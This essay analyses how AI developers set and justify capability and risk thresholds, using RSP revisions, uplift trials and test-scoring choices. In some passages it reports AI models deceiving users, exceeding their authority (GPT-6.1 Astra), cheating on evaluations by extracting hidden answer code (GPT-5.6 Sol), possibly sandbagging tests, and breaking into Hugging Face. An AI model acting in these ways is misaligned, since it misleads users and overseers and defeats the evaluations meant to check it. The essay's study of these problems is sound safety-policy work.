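A score below a cut-off shows that a model is safe only if several assumptions hold. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers should state and defend these assumptions. They list three for tests of an existing model, which apply to the invented trial as follows.

- **The threats are complete.** The developer tested for a handful of people with undergraduate training and a known agent. It must have good reason to think that it has not overlooked another dangerous route, such as a trained scientist with a new agent.
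- **The test stands in for the real task.** The volunteers wrote plans and did not make anything. A poor plan is reassuring only if someone who cannot write a good one also cannot carry out an attack.
- **The testers got the best out of the model.** If an attacker could get more help from it than the coached volunteers did, 1.8 is too low.

When developers use early-warning tests to judge future models, they also assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and that the gap will be long enough to act in. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently give a robust justification for such a gap.

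They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, where this is safe, and have outside experts review them. Regulators could then halt development, and some releases, if tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. This is far more demanding than STREAM, because a developer might have to stop even if all its scores were below the cut-offs.

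How often that would happen depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, because testers can consult specialists and give themselves better access to the model than an attacker would have. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions about systems that might cause harm on their own, since such a system could find a route that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test. If applied strictly today, their rule would probably stop any developer that relied on these tests to show that a highly capable system could not act dangerously by itself.

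Their argument supports publishing the assumptions as well as the number. They say that without the assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests it took. A reader who knew only that the trial had scored 1.8 against a threshold of 2.0 could tell that the developer had kept to its rule, but not whether the rule was a good one.

### Limits on the risk itself

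Cut-offs and capability thresholds are proxies for harm, which is what people care about. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider risk thresholds, which limit harm directly. For example, a company or regulator might decide that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds could use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for both hacking and biological weapons, so a company would be less likely to be strict about one and careless about the other without noticing.

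Koessler and colleagues give the limits that some other industries use.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
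| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Many industries use two risk limits, as the nuclear regulators do. When a risk falls between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Regulators' risk thresholds look more scientific than they are. Most regulators seem to have copied them from another industry or country, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British and Swiss thresholds for unacceptable risk differ by a factor of 100,000. An AI company could therefore cite regulatory precedent for very different thresholds.

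### A worked example, and what is missing

The invented developer allowed its model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Taking 1,000 as the number of deaths, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = 0.1 \text{ deaths per year},$$

or one death every ten years on average. If the attack also did £10 billion of damage, the expected cost would be £1 million a year. To a large company this may sound tolerable. Yet 1 in 10,000 is the chance of 1,000 deaths that the British regulators of dangerous transport regard as unacceptable.

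Suppose the developer adopts the British "acceptable" figure of 1 in a million instead. The expected loss falls to 0.001 deaths per year. With the same guesses as before, ten groups a year that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the largest uplift it can allow comes from

$$10 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times (u-1) = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

which gives $u = 1.01$. The model could raise each group's chance of success by only 1%, where the original limit let the model double it. No trial with sixty volunteers could detect so small an effect.

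The calculation is simple, but AI developers lack most of the inputs, including the number of groups and their chance of success. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and society's weak points.

Severity is just as uncertain. The developer's limit covers any attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If a typical attack killed a million, the expected loss at the same probability would be 100 deaths a year. Very different disasters can also have the same expected loss. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a million deaths both give 0.1 deaths a year. Regulators more commonly set several pairs of probability and severity than a single pair, at least for deaths.

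A developer also has to decide whether its baseline, the risk without its model, includes the help that attackers already get from other companies' models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also count the models they expect competitors to release, every company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Someone also has to decide how much benefit justifies the risk. Maritime regulators estimated the benefits of aviation from airlines' revenue and applied the resulting ratio of risk to benefit to shipping, but an AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery made with AI.

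For these reasons, even Koessler and colleagues do not want risk thresholds to decide releases yet. They recommend using them to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk estimate above the limit might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. It would be one consideration among several, and could count for more if the estimates improved. They also think that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limits, because companies would otherwise be deciding how much danger the public should accept.

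### What the surveyed experts wanted

The survey by Schuett and colleagues gives some idea of how widely experts share these views, though Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, so the survey and that paper are not fully independent. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts: 268 members of a network run by the OECD and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any. These are some of the average ratings.

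| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Companies should publicly disclose when they exceed thresholds | 0.81 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
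| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

In the survey, 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest neutral share for any statement. The survey shows moderate support for numerical thresholds, but it is not direct evidence on publishing them, since an assessor or regulator could verify a threshold that the public never sees.

When a model exceeds a capability threshold, the experts supported telling the company's board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04) more strongly than making a public announcement. Private-sector participants supported telling a public body much less than everyone else did (0.50 against 1.33), but they made up only about a fifth of participants. Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral average for the strict rule on risk thresholds mainly to the unreliability of current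 methods for estimating risk.

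## The case for qualitative judgement and confidential thresholds

Some developers are more sceptical of strict release rules than the surveyed experts were. They think no single score should decide a release, and they keep some of their figures private. A company could rely on judgement without keeping its figures private, as Anthropic did when it published its cut-offs for Claude Opus 4 and then let its judgement override them. Another company could follow a strict numerical rule without publishing it.

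### How a holistic determination works

In a holistic determination, a company weighs several kinds of evidence together without fixing in advance how much each will count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets out the procedure for its Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Company specialists list the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each model, they collect test results and describe the protections and how well these work. They then assess how much risk remains from each threat, form an overall view, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision and inform the board. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the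 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

Each kind of evidence makes up for weaknesses in the others. Test scores are easy to compare between models, but the tests may not resemble a real attack. Expert red-teamers, who probe a model for dangerous help, can notice things the test's designers didn't think of, but they may disagree about what they saw. Uplift studies involve real people, but they are slow and usually small. Tests of safeguards show how much of a model's dangerous ability users can reach, and records of attempted misuse show what people try after release.

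The invented developer can illustrate why one score is not enough. Suppose its model A has an uplift of 2.2, above the cut-off of 2.0, but only one group of attackers in ten can get past the safeguards. Model B has an uplift of 1.8 and no safeguards. If $f$ is the share of groups that obtain the model's help, the yearly risk it adds is about

$$N \times p \times (u-1) \times f.$$

If ten groups a year each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, model A adds 1.2 in 100,000 to the risk and model B adds 8 in 100,000. A rule based on uplift alone would block A and allow B, although B adds more than six times as much risk.

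This is a good argument against relying on one number, but the developer could still publish a rule that used two. The argument for judgement is stronger when the evidence can't all be measured in the same unit. If a virologist reports that the model suggested a worrying method that no test covered, nobody can convert that report into points of uplift. STREAM's fictional developer partly avoided the problem by counting how many of five conditions held, but someone still had to choose the conditions and decide that three were enough.

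The main objection is that holistic judgement gives discretion to the people who gain most from a release. One critic, commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 announcement of an earlier revision, complained that employees would design tests as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release. Anthropic partly accepts the difficulty. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The company would ultimately like third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

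### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds to risk thresholds for now. It cites the lack of accident records and the fact that AI models could fail in new ways. Harm also depends on complicated interactions between the technology and society. For example, the same biological skill might help one user develop a drug and another make a weapon. Setting an acceptable level of risk involves value judgements too, which the Forum thinks many parties should discuss.

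Capability thresholds are a compromise because companies can measure capabilities more easily than risk, and capabilities are more closely related to danger than training compute is. The Forum accepts that a capability threshold alone can miss how people will use a system after release. It thinks risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions if reliable ways to estimate risk emerge.

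Capability thresholds can be numerical, but qualitative judgement matters more at a later stage, when a company decides whether a model with a dangerous capability has become safe enough to release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies then consider the model's capabilities, the expected effect of the safeguards, and how well society could withstand the harm. The test in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and in Amazon's it is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

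Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, it must "rigorously confirm" that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. But a company that cannot yet estimate risk reliably will struggle to confirm rigorously that the risk will not rise. In this respect, OpenAI's qualitative standard needs much the same evidence as a numerical one.

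### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to add specified protections or pause if a model reached a given capability. In October 2024, it stopped requiring prespecified tests and instead asked its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they represented, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold, because it did not think the science was good enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

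Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a much larger change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped each crossed threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

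Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. RAND had described the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry.

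Only the ambiguity of the tests bears directly on whether to set numerical thresholds. Slow governments and costly protections are reasons not to promise a pause, but a company could drop that promise and still publish the scores that would worry it. Ambiguity doesn't rule out numerical thresholds either, because a company can set one cut-off for ruling a danger out and another for ruling it in, as Anthropic did for its planning trial. Anthropic's best reply is that two cut-offs don't help much if every new model scores between them.

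The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare them crossed, because crossing one could have led to expensive protections or a pause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. They at first disliked Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but came to think that admitting constraints was better than keeping promises the company would not follow. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies.

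Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. On the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. A defender of the change argued that the original plan had depended on regulation. Since that now looked extremely unlikely, he thought it reasonable for Anthropic to rely on transparency instead.

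Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and still maintains that it cannot specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of the revisions shows how hard it can be to compare thresholds expressed in words. Until May, the threshold for novel weapons required that a model could significantly help to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new threshold is easier to reach because it covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but harder because the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change affected Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5 the following month.

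Version 3.0 also introduced public safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to find ways past its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report such weaknesses. Anthropic planned to judge this by writing a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and it reported that it had met the goal in October, almost three months early. Readers get a target and a date, but Anthropic sets the target and grades its own performance. Williams and Freund make the same criticism of the new transparency measures in general.

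### What attackers could learn

The simplest argument for secrecy is that attackers might learn something useful from what companies publish. Anthropic allows itself to redact passages of its Risk Reports that someone could exploit to cause harm. The risk depends on which figure is disclosed. An attacker who knows that the invented developer's cut-off is 2.0 learns almost nothing about how to make a weapon. Detailed results for one difficult step would be more useful, especially if every company published them, because the attacker could then choose the best model for that step.

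Safeguard thresholds could also help attackers. The invented developer allows at most 1 successful attempt in 100. An attacker who knew this, and assumed that the true rate was close to the limit and that attempts were independent, could calculate the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts as

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The attacker might therefore decide to persist. But anyone can learn roughly the same thing by trying, and the developer's monitoring should catch many people who make 100 attempts.

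The usual reply is that companies can give sensitive details to a regulator or an independent assessor. Under Anthropic's version of this, outside reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion of it, including whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the redactions prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. Its leaders, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive. Anthropic has since let the trust request a review as well, and must now disclose in general terms when it has redacted something.

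Confidential review addresses the risk of publishing details that would really help attackers, but it doesn't justify hiding harmless cut-offs. Companies also redact material for commercial reasons, and an outsider could easily mistake these for safety reasons.

### When a number becomes a promise

Publishing a number can also create legal risk. If a law or contract holds a company to its published framework, a cut-off of 2.0 may become a binding commitment. Suppose the invented developer's honest estimate of the right cut-off is 2.0, but it would face a penalty for releasing a model that scored 2.2. It could protect itself by publishing 3.0 instead, or only the words "significantly help". The company that published the most careful and specific threshold would then face the greatest risk of punishment.

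The incentive Williams and Freund describe suggests this concern is realistic, since even a voluntary policy can give a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. There is less direct evidence about legal exposure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Its stated purpose is to keep the policy focused on the worst risks, not to avoid liability. Still, separating the documents lets a company explain its thinking in one of them without making every sentence a legal commitment.

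A regulator could reduce the problem by protecting good-faith revisions. For example, it could accept a change from 2.0 to 2.5 if the developer recorded its reasons before running the test, and reserve penalties for changes that were hidden or made after a bad result. Anthropic already requires its board to approve changes to the policy, and publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of the differences. This makes changes visible but doesn't stop the company from making them after seeing a score. The protection would have to be narrow. If any revision counted as good faith, the critics on LessWrong would be right that the company has promised nothing.

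### Precise figures from imprecise evidence

A number can also make a judgement look more certain than it is, even apart from statistical error. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$ times.

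The arithmetic is exact, but someone has to estimate how much progress a normal year would have brought without help from AI. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Since July, meeting it has required progress twice as fast as both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate seen over at least three earlier generations of models. Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. These changes made the threshold harder to reach, although the multiple is still two. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

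Developers could answer most of this argument by publishing their uncertainty. They could give a range, list the assumptions behind it, and state what they will do if a result falls inside it. Vague wording can sound just as confident as a number. If a company writes only that its model "does not significantly help" attackers, readers can't tell how close the decision was.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

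The best recent example of qualitative judgement is from September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authority without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on describing its work to users.

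The decision involved the kind of trade-off that defenders of holistic judgement have in mind. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", a tendency to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI decided this did not make up for the other failures. An average across all these qualities might have risen even as the model became less honest.

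Outsiders could verify very little of this. The press accounts give no numerical standard, score or error rate, so "the bar" could have been a confidential number or the opinion of the people who made the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them. Readers therefore knew which behaviours worried OpenAI, but not how far the model fell short, whether OpenAI had set the bar before testing, or whether the previous version would have met it.

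The case shows that a company can stop an important release without a public threshold. It is weaker evidence that internal standards are reliable, because OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the summer, and it had announced a pause in some of its training only the week before. The same standard might work less well when a company is under less scrutiny. The case is also a poor example of why thresholds need to be secret. Publishing a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority, such as once in 1,000 tasks, would not have helped anyone build a weapon, though the concerns about legal commitments and false precision would still apply.

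Anthropic made a similar decision in November. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said it might last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress. The report gives no measurable condition for starting, so although outsiders may be able to find out in January whether training has begun, they will have to trust the company's judgement that it was ready.

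## Whether test scores are precise enough to set a limit

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because its test results had become too ambiguous to support many firm conclusions. Some of the ambiguity in a score is sampling error, the effect of luck in a small test. A score also depends on how the testers ran the model and marked its answers. Even an undisputed score may be a poor guide to the harm people fear. A longer test reduces sampling error but not the other two problems.

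### Luck in a small test

Suppose the invented developer gives its model 50 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, with a cut-off of 60%. The model gets 28 right, or 56%. With 50 other questions of the same kind, it might have got 25 or 32. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

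or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from 42% to 70%.

A developer with a published cut-off of 60% can reach opposite verdicts on the same score of 56%, depending on its decision rule. If it compares the score itself with the cut-off, the model is below it, but if it requires the upper end of the interval to be below 60%, it can't rule the capability out.

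The lenient rule would quite often miss a model that is above the cut-off. A model that would get 65% of all such questions right has nearly a one in five chance of scoring below 60% on a set of 50. The strict rule, which passes a model only if it gets 23 or fewer right, would pass that same model less than once in 100 tries. But it would pass a model with a true rate of 50%, comfortably below the cut-off, only about a third of the time. In the other cases, the developer would have to do more testing or add safeguards that the model didn't need.

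With 500 questions and the same 56% score, the interval narrows to between about 52% and 60.4%, so the model still doesn't pass the strict rule. Passing would take about 600 questions. Writing that many is expensive when each needs a specialist. The four tests that OpenAI used for its lower biological threshold in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have between 60 and 322 questions.

The formula also overstates the precision of some tests, because it assumes that the questions are independent. One of OpenAI's tests has 156 questions, with three on each laboratory protocol. An error about a protocol may cause a model to get all three wrong, so the test provides less information than 156 independent questions would. The cut-off is also uncertain, because OpenAI set it at the level of the 80th-percentile expert and estimated that level from 12 people. The estimate depends mostly on the two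 or three best of them.

Uncertainty in test scores is not a reason to prefer qualitative judgement, because a panel of specialists reviewing 28 correct answers out of 50 has the same uncertain evidence whether or not anyone has published a cut-off.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

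| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a rule required extra protections above 50 hours, the model would be below the limit under METR's usual scoring, even at the upper end of the interval. Under either of the other scoring methods, the estimate would be above the limit. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of those estimates, 71 and 270 hours, because it accounts for chance under one scoring method but not for the choice of method. Readers can therefore be overconfident if they take a published interval to cover all of the uncertainty.

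It isn't obvious how to score attempts in which a model exploits a loophole, because they don't show whether it could have done the work honestly. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, and counting them as successes probably overstates it. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that under METR's usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

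METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The case gives some support to holistic judgement, since METR reached a reasonable conclusion after its main measurement had failed. It is a weaker example of independent checking, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

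### When the model refuses

Refusals cause a similar problem, because a developer learns little about what a model can do when the model declines to answer. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get what it called a "conservative upper bound". OpenAI had kept its thresholds for these tests internal in spring 2025 but published them for Astra, so readers can see what difference it made to count refusals as correct.

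| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, which covers things people usually learn only in a laboratory, applying the refusal rule raises Astra's score from well below the threshold to well above it. This increases the number of tests on which Astra is above the threshold from two to three, out of four. OpenAI treated the model as having reached its High threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

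SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refusals and reports the percentage of the remaining questions answered correctly. On the tacit knowledge test, 16 questions separate the scores of 63.3% and 90.0%. If those 16 were the only refusals, SecureBio's method would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that OpenAI's rule is a choice about whether it is better to overestimate a capability or to miss it. She considers the choice defensible but objects that OpenAI presents it like any other technical detail. She is right that better statistics would not settle it. OpenAI's preference for overestimating seems sensible when the aim is to rule out a danger, because missing a dangerous capability is usually the worse mistake.

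The rule works badly for tracking progress, though, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributed some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training, which had made the model refuse more often. If a regulator compared adjusted scores from one model to the next, a developer that trained its model to be more careful could appear to have made it more dangerous.

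Developers can avoid most of this by testing a version of the model that they have trained not to refuse. OpenAI did so for Critical, its higher biological threshold. Even that version doesn't always show the model's full ability. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the version trained not to refuse scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher figure, which was still below its threshold of 0.60.

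Sampling error also matters. OpenAI reported that Astra scored below the 54% threshold on the test of published protocols. The standard error formula gives an interval of about 36% to 55% around the adjusted score. Because that interval includes the threshold, the test would not have ruled out the capability under a strict rule. The reported result probably didn't affect OpenAI's decision, since the three other tests already indicated the opposite.

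### The software around the model

Testers connect a model to a test through software called a harness, which determines, for example, what the model can remember from one step to the next. The choice of harness can greatly change scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by ARC Prize. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. The first, which ARC Prize uses for all companies' models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

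The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. On the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the level of reasoning effort. On the harness with OpenAI's features, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none. The best run with OpenAI's features also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

OpenAI had already claimed in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted having made it too. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement, but a reader who saw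 only the two headline numbers could not have told how much of the gap came from the model.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they serve different purposes. A common harness is fairer for comparing companies, but ruling out a danger is better done with the set-up an attacker would use, normally whichever works best. A safety rule that has to do both may therefore need two scores for each model. A company could choose the weaker harness on purpose, but the scores can differ even when every tester is honest.

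Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are more sceptical. They conclude that tests can show the minimum a model can do but never the maximum, because nobody can tell whether a better method will be found later. OpenAI likewise described its tests of Astra as a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart cite an earlier hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

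Taken strictly, this would mean that no score below a cut-off could rule out a capability. But a developer rarely needs to know the most a model could do in anyone's hands. To rule out help for the handful of attackers in the invented scenario, the developer's testers only have to get more out of the model than those attackers could. As they do in *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people but not for systems that act on their own. They thought the tests of 2024 fell short even for misuse.

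### From a test to a laboratory

The most careful attempt to measure real uplift in biology is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

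Their main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the lower rate with AI offers little reassurance. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. That is four times the size of this trial, which was already the largest of its kind.

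Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a regulator had set a limit of 2, like the invented developer's, the best public evidence available would not have shown whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed it, because the estimate is below 2 but the interval extends above it. The estimate also deserves some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished.

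Whether a model exceeds the limit would also depend on which outcome the regulator had chosen. People with AI did not finish the central tasks more often than people without it, but a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the same trial, a model could therefore exceed a limit based on intermediate steps but not one based on completed tasks.

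The result is far from what one would expect from written tests. Several models in the trial beat experts on biology questions, and Claude Opus 4 had scored 2.53 in Anthropic's trial of written plans. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to it.

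Even this trial did not test the real harm. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find, and they simplified some of the work, so real attackers would have a harder time in these respects. But attackers might also be more skilled, have more than eight weeks, or use AI better than people with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst case. For setting thresholds, it is mainly useful for showing how much results on a written test can differ from results in the laboratory. A cut-off for a written test needs some allowance for that difference.

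The allowance is often a matter of opinion. OpenAI wrote that choosing a cut-off was difficult for three of the four tests it now uses for its Critical biological threshold, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### Models that turn scores into risk

Some researchers try to estimate the risk of real-world harm from test results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes these efforts as still at an early stage. In one of its examples, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, uses historical studies and forecasts to convert test results into an estimate of bioterrorism risk.

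The most detailed public example is about hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a general method that they set out in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They modelled nine kinds of attack, one of which is a criminal group that holds a small company's data to ransom. The expected loss in a year is

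$$\text{groups} \times \text{attempts per group} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The researchers built the ransom model in six steps.

1. They chose the scenario by asking which attackers, targets and methods were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
2. They divided the attack into stages, such as getting into the network and moving through it. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.
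3. They estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, from past incidents and published statistics, and had an expert check the figures.
4. They chose two hacking benchmarks to stand for an AI model's ability, and ranked the tasks in them by difficulty.
5. They asked nine cybersecurity experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and then answered again.
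6. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

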